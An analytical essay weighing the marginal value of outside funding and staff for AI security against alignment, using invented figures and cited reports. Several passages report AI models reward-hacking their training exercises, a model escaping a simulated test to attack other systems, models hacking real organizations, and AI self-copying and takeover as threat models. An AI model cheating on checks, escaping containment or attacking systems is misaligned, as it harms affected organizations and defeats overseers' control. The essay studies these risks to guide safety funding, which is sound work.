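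As an invented example, suppose a protection would prevent an incident costing $2 billion that had a 5% chance of producing a law worth $30 billion. Preventing the incident would save $2 billion but give up an expected $1.5 billion from the law. If the chance of a law were 10%, prevention would give up an expected $3 billion and do more harm than good. Whether prevention is worthwhile therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows.

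Governments became more active after July. Dey reports that by the end of August, the Trump administration had finalized voluntary cybersecurity tests and European regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House later drew up an accord that, according to Amodei, encouraged companies to admit independent evaluators. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were still building in Washington at the end of November. These developments are consistent with the claim, but the tests are voluntary, and the incidents were not the only cause for concern. Amodei had written before July that Mythos Preview made AI's risks "undeniable". A demonstration of a model's capabilities may alarm governments even if no one is hacked.

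The claim also covers less of AI security than it seems to. It applies mainly to containment, where a failure can affect other companies' systems. If a foreign state would have kept a theft secret, preventing it doesn't remove a public warning that could have led to regulation.

Some security work produces warnings. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs for break-ins by its own models and found that they had hacked three organizations. Google didn't report its model's May break-ins until September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. Better monitoring and rules on reporting incidents would give the public more warnings, including about failures that did little damage.

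Under an exception to the argument, strong controls become very important once AI systems could take over if nobody contained them. The argument includes no date for that stage and leaves open that it could come soon, so a company that held back its protections to let small incidents happen would risk being unprepared for a large one.

### Outside work that draws in company money

Outside work can also lead companies to spend more, in which case d is negative. In the earlier data-centre rebuild example, $100 million of research caused the company to spend $1.4 billion, so d was −14 and each dollar of research saved society $150.

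Chaver gives two real cases. She says that developers adopted RAND's report on securing model weights as a voluntary standard, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to it in their safety policies. Her other case is research on location verification, which would let a chip's seller or a government check where the chip is. IAPS, a policy research organization, first promoted the idea publicly. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the chipmaker Nvidia then developed it as a feature.

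Neither case shows how much the companies would have spent otherwise. A developer can mention RAND's levels in a policy without buying more protection. Nvidia sells chips under export controls, so it might have developed location checks anyway. Still, both projects cost little compared with what an AI company spends, and even a small effect on a developer's plans could be worth more than a report costs.

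One company's spending can also prompt another's. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good practices to attract staff and customers. thezvi is more doubtful in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noting that Anthropic and then OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees but gave them less, partly to protect intellectual property. When a developer commits to a protection and delivers only part of it, a donor may still do some good by funding the rest.

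### Which security work companies would buy anyway

The case for outside funding therefore varies with the kind of security work. The displacement rates below are invented, but their order follows from the evidence above. Each row assumes that an outside dollar would save society $10 if it displaced no company spending.

| Kind of work | Displacement rate (d) | Value of an outside dollar |
|---|---|---|
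| Routine defence of company systems | 0.9 | $1 |
| Containing and monitoring AI agents | 0.7 | $3 |
| Policy | 0.3 | $7 |
| Research toward SL5 | 0.2 | $8 |
| Shared standards | −0.5 | $15 |

Developers already pay for routine security. In 2025, NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported that Anthropic was hiring an in-house security team, limiting employees' access to sensitive data and searching its offices for listening devices. A donor who pays for similar work at a well-funded developer is probably saving the developer money.

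Containment shows how quickly a displacement rate can change. Chaver thought people outside the AI safety community were highly unlikely to work on protecting systems from rogue AI, but since July large companies have had an obvious commercial reason to do it. Donors may still be needed for more ambitious research, such as work on controls that would work against much more capable systems.

Chaver sees a large gap between the security that customers now demand and what SL5 requires. She says developers' security teams concentrate on urgent, short-term work, which leaves outsiders to test ideas that the companies will need later. This keeps displacement low for SL5 research, but Anthropic's restricted clusters suggest that at least one developer has started to pay for more demanding protection. d should rise as companies approach each level.

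Shared standards are the most likely to produce a negative d, because a standard that several developers adopt commits each of them to spending. A standard that only describes what they already do would have no effect.

In policy, companies may support the laws a donor favors or oppose them. thezvi reports that Amodei supports three bills, including one on chip security, and that kind of lobbying could replace some of what a donor would have funded. Companies that oppose a law may spend more to defeat it, which would cancel part of the donor's work but also cost the companies money.

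### Alignment work that improves products

Displacement counts against security only if it is worse there than in alignment. With separate rates d_S and d_A, security has the higher return on an outside dollar when

(V_S/V_A) × (A/S) × (1 − d_S)/(1 − d_A) > 1

Suppose that spending has the same 12-to-1 ratio as the headcounts in the running example and that the value weights are equal. The left side then gives security's advantage:

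| Security funded | Alignment funded | d_S | d_A | Security's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine defence | Ambitious research | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Routine defence | Product improvement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 12 |
| Research toward SL5 | Ambitious research | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Research toward SL5 | Product improvement | 0.2 | 0.9 | 96 |

Companies pay for a good deal of alignment work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists both alignment and security among the areas where the company must improve quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month because models were learning to cheat on them faster than staff could fix the problem. It flagged more than 10% of the exercises and restored them only after repairs.

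To test the effects of such cheating, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 exercises that models could cheat on. The resulting model would break out of a simulated test and attack other simulated systems. The company's existing models did not behave that badly in the same simulations. Preventing this is alignment work by any ordinary definition, and it is also good business, because customers don't want a coding model that fakes its results. An outside group that offered to fix the exercises would probably displace about as much company spending as one that offered to manage the company's passwords.

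By contrast, more speculative alignment research, such as a method for supervising systems far more capable than today's, may bring a developer no revenue for years. A donor will therefore overstate the case for security by comparing the best security projects with alignment work that improves products, and understate it by comparing routine defence with speculative alignment research.

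## Returns in a field of a few dozen people

The arithmetic so far assumes that an additional worker does more good in a field of 50 people than in a field of 500, but the opposite could be true when a field is this small. A lone engineer may achieve almost nothing until colleagues with other skills arrive, and a half-protected data centre may be about as easy to steal from as an unprotected one.

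### Why early returns might rise

80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that an organization's fifth employee can easily add more than its fourth. With more staff, people can specialize rather than do everything as a lone founder must, and tasks that don't grow with the organization, such as legal registration, take up a smaller share of their time. The article's example is Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It had five staff when its membership roughly doubled in a year, and its cost per new member was falling. Part of that gain probably came from people pledging more readily when others had done so, an effect that does little to help someone design a data centre.

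The argument is also about single organizations, whereas the 50 FTE in AI security are the part-time work of about 120 people in many places. Some of their groups are probably small enough for the argument to apply. Suppose a new security lab needs three people for management, legal work and secure computing, and each researcher after that adds 2 units of good (all figures are invented). With four staff the lab produces 2 units, or 0.5 per person. With twelve it produces 18, or 1.5 per person. As *Concave and convex altruism* points out, fixed overhead like this makes the average rise as the lab grows, even though each extra researcher adds the same amount. The return is low for whoever founds the lab, and we can't tell from a headcount whether the next person will found a lab or join one.

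Whole fields also take work to set up. *A cause can be too neglected*, a post prompted by obscure animal welfare problems such as the treatment of baitfish, lists several obstacles: nobody has built up the basic knowledge, new staff have no mentors, and donors have never heard of the problem. AI security also lacks mentors, but it is otherwise better off. It can draw on decades of work on encryption and access control, and since the Hugging Face break-in, few donors need persuading that AI systems can cause security incidents.

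Some work also needs several specialties at once. According to Chaver, technical groups outside the AI companies need security engineers who understand AI systems from the hardware up, people who know what a frontier developer could realistically adopt, and attackers as skilled as a state's to test the result. Suppose a useful team needs one of each, and the field has 25 engineers, 20 people who know what developers could adopt, and 5 expert attackers. The number of attackers limits the field to five teams, so a sixth attacker would make another team possible but a 26th engineer would not.

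Defences can have rising returns for a different reason. In the earlier invented example, a state has nine independent routes into a developer, each with a 20% chance of working in a given year. Closing the first route lowers the chance of a theft that year from 87% to 83%. Closing the last lowers it from 20% to zero, about six times the improvement.

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman objects to the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. A burglar who breaks a lock still has to get past the alarm. If an attacker must pass through several layers, each of which stops 80% of attempts, the first layer lowers the chance of success from 100% to 20%, the second to 4% and the third to 0.8%. Adding layers therefore has steeply diminishing returns, while closing alternative routes has rising returns. RAND's higher security levels require both, so the returns to security work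 as a whole could rise or diminish.

The same problem can arise between companies. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares systems that depend on everyone's total effort with those that depend on the smallest effort anyone makes. In the second case, reliability falls as more participants join, because there is a greater chance that one of them finds protection unusually costly. A state that wants a frontier model and doesn't care whose will attack the least protected developer. Ten specialists who perfect one company's defences may do little good until its competitors catch up.

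### An S-shaped curve

If returns rise at first and fall later, a graph of total good against staff looks like a stretched S. It is nearly flat at the start, becomes steep, and levels off when most of the good has been done. One formula with this shape is

total good = 1,000 × S² ÷ (S² + 200²)

Here 200 people achieve half of the possible 1,000 units. The formula and its numbers are invented. The table's last column shows what the logarithmic rule would predict if it matched the S-curve at 50 people.

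| Security staff (S) | Total good | Next worker adds | Logarithmic rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 25 | 15 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 59 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 500 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 800 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Until the field has about 115 people, each person who joins makes the next one more valuable. Someone who inferred high returns from seeing only 10 people in the field would overestimate those returns about twentyfold.

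In the running example, the 51st AI security worker still adds far more than the 0.17 units that the next alignment worker adds. But this depends on how many people AI security needs to achieve half the good. If it needed 1,000, the 51st would add only 0.1 units, and alignment would have the higher marginal return despite having twelve times the staff.

Rising returns can also strengthen the case for a large shift. On the curve in the table, growing the field from 50 people to 200 adds 441 units, compared with about 153 under the logarithmic rule. On the stretched curve, bringing in 950 people would add an average of about 0.5 units per person, three times what an alignment worker adds, even though the first of them would add little.

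For this reason, a commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* suggests defining neglectedness for an investment of a particular size instead of for one more dollar. *Concave and convex altruism* adds that donors facing rising returns need to coordinate. If ten donors each back a different project, all ten may stay too small to achieve much, even though the same money could have made one succeed.

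### When nobody knows the threshold

A good reply in defense of the logarithmic rule is that nobody knows where the steep part of the curve begins. Even if work on a security problem achieves nothing until the field reaches some critical size, uncertainty about that size smooths the expected returns, as in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Carl Shulman made the same point in a comment on *Concave and convex altruism*, which concedes that an unknown threshold gives a smoother curve, though perhaps still an S-shaped one.

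The smoothing also makes any particular push less likely to succeed, as finm (2024) explains in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. If the best guess is that success takes 80 people, adding 50 to the existing 50 looks certain to work. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 10 to 1,000 people, with each tenfold range equally likely, doubling the field raises the chance of success by only 15 percentage points. If the range is ten-thousandfold, doubling raises the chance by 7.5 points. Cotton-Barratt noted in a comment on the post that a single best guess can also mislead in the other direction. If the best guess is 500 people, adding 50 looks useless, but it still raises the chance by 15 points.

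The reply is weaker where people know that a job has a minimum size. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* allows for this with the example of a task that has a large, predictable part and an unpredictable part. Suppose a prototype that meets SL5, RAND's highest level, needs 80 people for known engineering and between 10 and 1,000 more for unsolved research. If a field of 50 added 40 people, it would still have no chance of finishing the prototype. Adding ten more would raise the chance to 15%. A known minimum like this is more likely in security because it relies on existing techniques.

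A field has many separate thresholds, which make its total returns smoother still, as Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour*. The logarithmic rule therefore seems a reasonable guess for someone who joins a working team, but it's a poor one for someone who would have to build the team first.

### The missing people and organizations

In Chaver's account of progress, a policy research organization defines an objective and proposes a strategy, a technical organization develops the strategy into something usable, and companies adopt the result through purchases, standards or regulation. She thinks the policy groups are the most mature and can absorb more people. Technical groups outside the AI companies are underdeveloped, and for many proposals they don't exist. Another policy researcher may therefore produce a good plan that no technical organization develops.

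Someone could fill the gap by starting a nonprofit research lab, a consultancy that builds prototypes to order, or a company that sells security products. Each needs a founder, and Chaver lists founders among the scarcest people, along with mid-career security engineers, AI infrastructure engineers, and people who can write technical standards and win support for them in industry or government. She also wants specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as specified. Academic security researchers would help with very secure designs, though she says they aren't always easy to fit into work that companies will adopt.

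Money can't quickly produce people with ten years' experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of evidence on hiring, finds that the wider field has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. To see how this could limit growth, suppose that 15 of the 50 people in AI security can each train two newcomers a year (the 15 and the two are invented), and that this proportion holds as the field expands. The field would then grow by 60% a year and take four years to reach 325 people, the target for a planner who gives the two fields equal value weights.

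Grantmaking has a similar limit. The review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and often leave promising proposals unfunded because they lack time to assess them. Longview Philanthropy grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and the review's author guesses that growing faster than that might lower quality.

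### What a mover has to deliver

Under logarithmic returns, the conversion factor, c, doesn't have to be high for a move to do good on balance. The condition is

c > (V_A/V_S) × (S/A)

| Alignment staff per security worker | Minimum c with equal value weights | Minimum c if alignment's weight is three times security's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

At the running example's ratio of 12 and equal weights, someone who does a tenth of a specialist's work should still move. At 2 to 1, near the bottom of the range that careful counting supports, she has to do more than half of a specialist's work. If alignment also has three times the value weight of security, she would have to outperform an established specialist by 50%.

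Nobody appears to have measured c, but it depends on how long the new work lasts. Suppose an alignment researcher spends a year retraining and then works at 80% of a specialist's level. Her c averages 0.4 over two years and 0.64 over five. At a ratio of 2, the move is worthwhile over five years but not over two, so someone who expects the decisive period for AI to come soon has less reason to retrain. If she also takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, c drops by 0.2 while that lasts.

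Chaver's list suggests which alignment researchers could move with the least loss. Those who have run large training jobs or built the software that serves models to users already have one of the scarce skills. Researchers in AI control have some of the relevant background, since two of her shortlisted problems are control problems. Someone who studies the mathematics of goals or reads the internal activity of models would probably have much more to learn. Changing course is easier within the field, since she expects anyone who finds one shortlisted problem intractable to switch to another without much trouble.

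The formula also assumes that the mover is an average alignment researcher, whose departure would lose alignment 0.17 units. The people with the highest c may be harder to replace. Suppose a senior researcher does one person's work and supervises four juniors who would be half as productive without her. If she leaves, alignment loses the work of three people, and the minimum c at a ratio of 12 rises from 0.08 to 0.25. Alignment is also a small field, and some parts of it are smaller still. The 2025 tally of safety organizations found only 12 people in theoretical work, so five departures would remove about 40% of them.

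### Adding people instead of moving them

Hiring an engineer from a bank takes nothing away from alignment, and the engineer already has the security skills. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 post, says such people could learn enough about AI safety from a week of reading and a weekend workshop. If that's right, their c is close to 1 almost immediately. One commenter is sceptical and thinks it depends on the role.

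*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, three to four times the 600 people in the running example's alignment field. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, though according to the review the average across all fellowships is probably no higher. If a tenth of 2,000 fellows went into security, they would outnumber its current specialists four to one.

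But the same review found very few programmes that prepare people for AI security. Demand is clear, since nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills. According to the review, future demand depends on how models such as Anthropic's Mythos change cybersecurity work. Most fellows are also junior, while Chaver most wants people in mid-career.

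*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships are poorly suited to established professionals, who would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for about three months of training with no promise of work afterwards. It proposes instead to invite people on the strength of their record, give them a short workshop, pay for their transition and match them with a cofounder. It cites Praxis, an event that did the first part of this with champion debaters, but gives no figures on how many changed careers. A commenter replies that some of the obstacles may be useful because they select for people who are really committed.

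If the number of researchers were growing, a planner would face a different decision. Suppose 100 people arrive who would be equally productive in either field, and both fields have a value weight of 100 units. The newcomers add 110 units if they all join security, but only 29 if they split between alignment and security in the present ratio of 12 to 1. Moving 100 existing alignment researchers with a c of 0.5 would gain 51. If the newcomers would otherwise have joined alignment, sending them to security means losing the value they would have added there, but that is only 15 units, and nobody has to abandon skills they have already learned.

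With enough newcomers, nobody needs to move from alignment to security. The table shows where a planner would place the newcomers if alignment starts with 600 people and security with 50.

| Alignment's value weight relative to security's | Newcomers who should all join security | Security's share of those who come later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 550 | 1/2 |
| 3 | the first 150 | 1/4 |
| 6 | the first 50 | 1/7 |
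| 12 | none | 1/13 |

At its recent growth rate of 21% a year, a technical safety workforce of 600 gains about 126 people annually. If alignment's weight is three times security's, the planner would send all of them to security and still have places to fill there. In practice, most of them couldn't do the work yet, so a shortage of trainers would limit the move long before security reached the size given by the formula.

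### The expected wave of money

New money could arrive faster than new people. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The figure closely follows a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, so giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion.

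That money is for every cause, so only a fraction would reach AI safety. The total is a projection, repeated by the head of an organization that TNW calls the largest expected beneficiary of the money. It would fall if AI companies lost value, and donors might then cut grants for outside scrutiny of AI just when that scrutiny was most needed. Even so, if 2% (an invented share) of $40 billion went to alignment and security, they would receive $800 million a year. Fox estimates current worldwide spending on alignment at under $400 million.

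Suppose donors gave $100 million of that to AI security, and each specialist cost $300,000 a year. The money would pay for 333 people for a year. But if 15 trainers can take on only 30 newcomers in the first year, the newcomers' salaries use up only $9 million. Offering the other $91 million as salaries would mostly drive up pay or draw in people whom nobody could supervise. *Concave and convex altruism* similarly distinguishes the short run, when a project's funding rises but its team doesn't grow, from the long run, when it can hire and reorganize. Returns usually diminish faster in the short run.

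A donor in that position could send the remainder to alignment for now, if alignment has room for it. Another option is to ease the limits on security's growth by funding mid-career transitions, training programmes and the early costs of new technical organizations. Those grants may show little for a year or two. TNW describes one such investment that became useful quickly. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. When OpenAI needed outside investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face the following July, Redwood's chief scientist was available to spend six days at the company.

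## What success in each field is worth

The examples so far have used invented value weights, usually equal for the two fields. The real weights depend partly on how the two problems are related, because the value of success in one field can depend on what happens in the other.

Let a be the chance that alignment succeeds and s the chance that security does. For illustration, take a = 0.2 and s = 0.5, and assume that success in one field doesn't affect the chance of success in the other.

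### Three relations between the problems

A good outcome may require both fields to succeed. If so, and if alignment succeeds with probability a = 0.2 and security with probability s = 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is a × s, or 0.1. Raising s by 0.1 adds 0.02 to that chance, while raising a by 0.1 adds 0.05. Better security helps less here because alignment fails four times out of five, and security can't produce a good outcome when alignment fails.

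If success in either field is enough, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − s), or 0.6. Adding 0.1 to s now raises that chance by 0.08, because security matters in the 80% of cases where alignment fails. Adding 0.1 to a still raises it by 0.05.

The fields may also guard against separate harms, in which case the value of success in one adds to the value of success in the other. If the two harms are equally bad, raising either field's chance of success by 0.1 saves, in expectation, 0.05 of everything at stake.

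| Relation | Gain from adding 0.1 to s | Gain from adding 0.1 to a | V_S/V_A | Security's advantage at A/S = 12 | Security's advantage at A/S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Either sufficient | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Separate, equally bad harms | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

The last three columns assume that returns are logarithmic and that 1% more staff adds as much to s as to a. If there are 12 alignment researchers for every security worker, the next worker does more good in security whichever relation holds. If there are only 2 for every security worker, the next worker does more good in alignment if success in both fields is necessary.

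Pessimism about alignment is a reason to work on security only if security can substitute for alignment. Lowering a to 0.02 raises V_S/V_A to almost 2 if either field is sufficient, but reduces it to 0.04 if both are necessary. In the second case, the next worker does about twice as much good in alignment as in security, even at a staffing ratio of 12. A pessimist who thinks extra staff would barely raise a is an exception, but if both fields are necessary, that person should expect little from work in either.

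### Which relation the published arguments support

In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and Sella Nevo of RAND argue that safety requires security. Lahav says "you can't be safe if you're not secure", because someone who gets access to a model can fairly easily remove many of its safeguards. A thief could therefore do so even if alignment researchers had succeeded.

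This puts their argument in the "both necessary" row, where V_S/V_A equals a/s and the field with the lower chance of success has the larger weight. At s = 0.5 that field is alignment. But 0.5 may be far too high an estimate of security's chance of success against attacks by states. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If s is 0.1, adding 0.1 to it still gains 0.02, while adding 0.1 to a gains only 0.01. Security would then have the larger value weight, regardless of staff numbers.

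Treating security as strictly necessary also assumes that every theft ends in disaster. If only 30% of thefts do (an invented figure) and s is again 0.5, adding 0.1 to s gains 0.006, compared with 0.085 for adding 0.1 to a. Alignment would then have a slight edge even with 12 times as many staff as security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay Situational Awareness draws on all three relations. He warns that a terrorist or rogue state with a stolen model could get around any safety layer, which makes both fields necessary. He fears that China would use stolen weights to overtake the United States and dominate it, which aligning the model wouldn't prevent. He also calls security the first line of defence against misaligned AI, because a developer could build and test a dangerous system on an isolated cluster, with security as a backup for alignment.

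Aschenbrenner also thinks security can raise a. He argues that a developer one or two years ahead of its rivals would have some time to make its systems safe, that one with a lead of a month or two would have none, and that a theft could reduce the longer lead to the shorter one. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of success if the lead holds and a 10% chance if someone steals the model. With s = 0.5, the average is still 20%. But if a good outcome requires both security and alignment, it can happen only when the lead holds, so the 30% chance applies, and adding 0.1 to s gains 0.03 instead of 0.02. This benefit depends entirely on the leader using the time for safety.

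Chaver treats security mainly as a backup, which matters most if nobody solves alignment in time. Using untrusted AI labour safely and stopping rogue deployments fit this description well, but very few people work on them. Stopping people from stealing the weights fits less well, because the developer still has a misaligned model. Still, she expects much of the work to help against rogue AI, states and terrorists. A control that stops a spy from copying the weights, for example, may also stop a model from copying itself.

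A contained AI that nobody can trust is worse than an aligned one, because someone has to keep containing it. If successful containment leads to a good outcome only half the time, adding 0.1 to s gains 0.04, half as much as in the table, and adding 0.1 to a gains 0.075. Security would then be a partial backup, with a smaller value weight than alignment.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) can support the case that alignment and security prevent separate harms. It lists five catastrophic risks related to AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. These include takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI by whoever controls it, and preventive war. The paper argues that the risks rest on such different assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Alignment mostly addresses takeover,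 and security addresses misuse by people who steal the AI.

Someone who steals a model to dominate the world needs it to obey, so success in alignment makes the theft more dangerous. This kind of misuse of aligned AGI therefore falls under the case where both fields are necessary, rather than the table's separate-harms case. Cruder misuse, such as getting help with a weapon, depends less on whether anyone has solved alignment, so it fits the separate-harms case better.

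A donor who is unsure which of the three relations holds could weight them equally. Adding 0.1 to either field's chance of success then gains 0.05 on average, whatever a and s are. Security's gain is proportional to a when both fields are necessary and to 1 − a when either is sufficient, so a cancels out of the average, as s does for alignment. This is a reasonable defence of the premise that V_S is close to V_A, as long as 1% more staff adds as much to one field's chance as to the other's.

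### How easily each chance improves

Between December 2024 and March 2025, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area. For importance, respondents scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For tractability, they scored whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

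| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security: controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Security: protecting weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Security: confidential and isolated computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Alignment: getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Alignment: debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Alignment: studying misalignment in simplified models | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
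| AI control: restraining untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| AI control: monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |

These experts don't seem to find security easier than alignment. They were most optimistic about AI control, which supports the case for security as a backup but adds little to the case for protecting weights. The groups of raters are tiny, and "severe harm" in the survey starts at 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, far below the catastrophes that most advocates of AI security have in mind. O'Brien and colleagues think the security areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes, so a question about $10 million may understate what work in them could achieve.

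The survey also asked about a fixed sum, whereas a value weight concerns a proportional increase. At $300,000 per person per year, $10 million pays for about 17 people for two years. That is a third of a field of 50 and less than 3% of a field of 600. If a third more security staff would bring no more progress than 3% more alignment staff, security is much less tractable in the sense used for V_S. The comparison is rough, since respondents rated narrow areas rather than whole fields. But multiplying these scores by neglectedness would count security's small size twice.

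Chaver argues that security problems are well defined and can draw on existing techniques. Brundage adds an argument specific to model weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and few people need direct access to the file, even at the company that built it. A data centre could therefore limit how much data leaves while still letting people use the model. Under a hypothetical limit of one gigabyte a day without review, a two-terabyte file would take more than five years to extract. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet traffic, which companies routinely protect even though billions of people depend on them.

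Brundage doesn't expect security to protect most research ideas, which leak easily. Rivals can also gain capabilities without stealing the weights, through distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers. In September 2026, American agencies said six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Brundage thinks such copies will sometimes fall short, so attackers will still want the weights. But if distillation gave a rival 60% of what a theft would (again an invented figure), perfect protection of the weights would deny the rival only the other 40%.

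The attackers are the larger worry. Lahav and Nevo report an estimate from people with intelligence backgrounds that China directly employs more than 100,000 hackers. Defenders today may also face methods that they won't hear about for decades. Nevo's example is a way to learn what a computer is processing from the electromagnetic radiation it gives off. A researcher published the technique in 1985, but intelligence agencies had been using it since the Second World War.

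Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even against an all-out private security effort. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. A donor may therefore be able to raise s against criminals but hardly at all against a determined state, unless the money helps get a government involved.

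One objection on Chaver's list is that a superintelligent system could defeat any defence. If so, more work on containment would add almost nothing to s for such a system. The objection is weaker for earlier systems, which might do useful research while contained, before anyone builds a superintelligent one. It doesn't weaken the case for stopping human thieves, unless they have a superintelligence to help them.

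Recent progress in alignment mostly concerns existing models. When Anthropic's models learned to cheat in training, its staff found and fixed many of the faulty tasks. This suggests that developers can detect some kinds of misalignment and trace them to a cause, at least in systems whose work people can still check.

It is much less clear whether this carries over to more capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that researchers who study weaker systems often struggle to tell whether their results generalize. Stronger models would be better test subjects and might do some of the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher but disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Google DeepMind still hopes that future AI will improve human oversight or make it unnecessary. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, warned against letting AI systems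 improve themselves without human oversight. Daily Sabah reports that he cited uncertainty about the safety of increasingly powerful models.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that lessons from current models carry over, and that they are worthless otherwise. V_A is then 30% of what it would be if they were certain to carry over, which raises security's advantage in the running example from 12 to 40. But someone that sceptical should also count fewer people as alignment researchers, which brings the advantage back down.

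A better argument for security is about timing. If alignment becomes easier to study as models improve, some of its funding can wait. Aschenbrenner says the infrastructure for protecting model weights takes years to build and needs repeated rounds of testing, so a developer can't buy it at the last minute. A funder who believes both claims has a reason to favour security now and alignment later, even if the two fields' value weights are equal over the whole period. But if the decisive systems arrive soon after the models that make alignment research easier, the delayed alignment funding will come too late.

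### Whether stronger security could do harm

*Hot Take*, a short forum post, argues that a higher s might make an AI race worse, whereas the calculations so far treat it as a pure gain. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race. On this argument, each step towards better security makes racing more attractive.

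If the argument were right, investors should have been staying away from the leading developers, because states could almost certainly steal their models. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, which the post's author admits is puzzling. The author also concedes that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly fear misuse.

Aschenbrenner expects the opposite effect, because a theft would leave two rivals level and give neither any time for caution. Security protects a lead on both his view and the post's, so the dispute is largely about what the leader would do with it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes policymakers who dismantle safety oversight in the belief that dominance in AI will bring security. A government that thinks this way might use a protected lead to go faster rather than to take more care.

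If both fields are necessary, raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 does net harm only if the extra racing lowers a from 0.2 to below about 0.17. A drop that small is plausible enough to take seriously. If either field is sufficient, racing would have to reduce a to zero to cancel the gain.

Some security measures would also slow development, as ProtoThema notes, and that could offset the incentive to race. Slower development might hold back alignment research too, if that research depends on having better models. Aschenbrenner answers companies that object to the slowdown by saying that a country is better off keeping its secrets and 90% of its speed than going at full speed and having everything stolen.

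Strong security could also concentrate power, because it leaves a capable model under its owner's sole control. The rightful owner could commit the misuse that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe without any theft. Aschenbrenner's programme is especially open to this objection. He wants heavy government involvement, intense vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and rigid limits on what each may know, all of which would make it harder to notice and challenge an abuse.

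The security Brundage envisages carries less of this risk. Several parties would have to approve any transfer of the weights, most research ideas would go unprotected, and some models would stay open to everyone. A rule requiring several people to sign off can restrain a chief executive as well as a spy, provided the executive can't replace them all. Outside scrutiny would help too, and Kaplan supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems. A donor who worries about concentration can favour such protections over secrecy in general.

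The last danger is a pre-emptive attack. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that rivals may attack a state to stop its new technology from shifting the balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states hold back from dangerous projects because their rivals could sabotage them. It calls hardening huge data centres "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise", and warns that even rumours of an attempt could alarm a rival. It also considers espionage stabilizing because it lets each side see what the other is doing. A state that can no longer spy on a project or quietly disrupt it may have to choose between accepting the risk and attacking openly.

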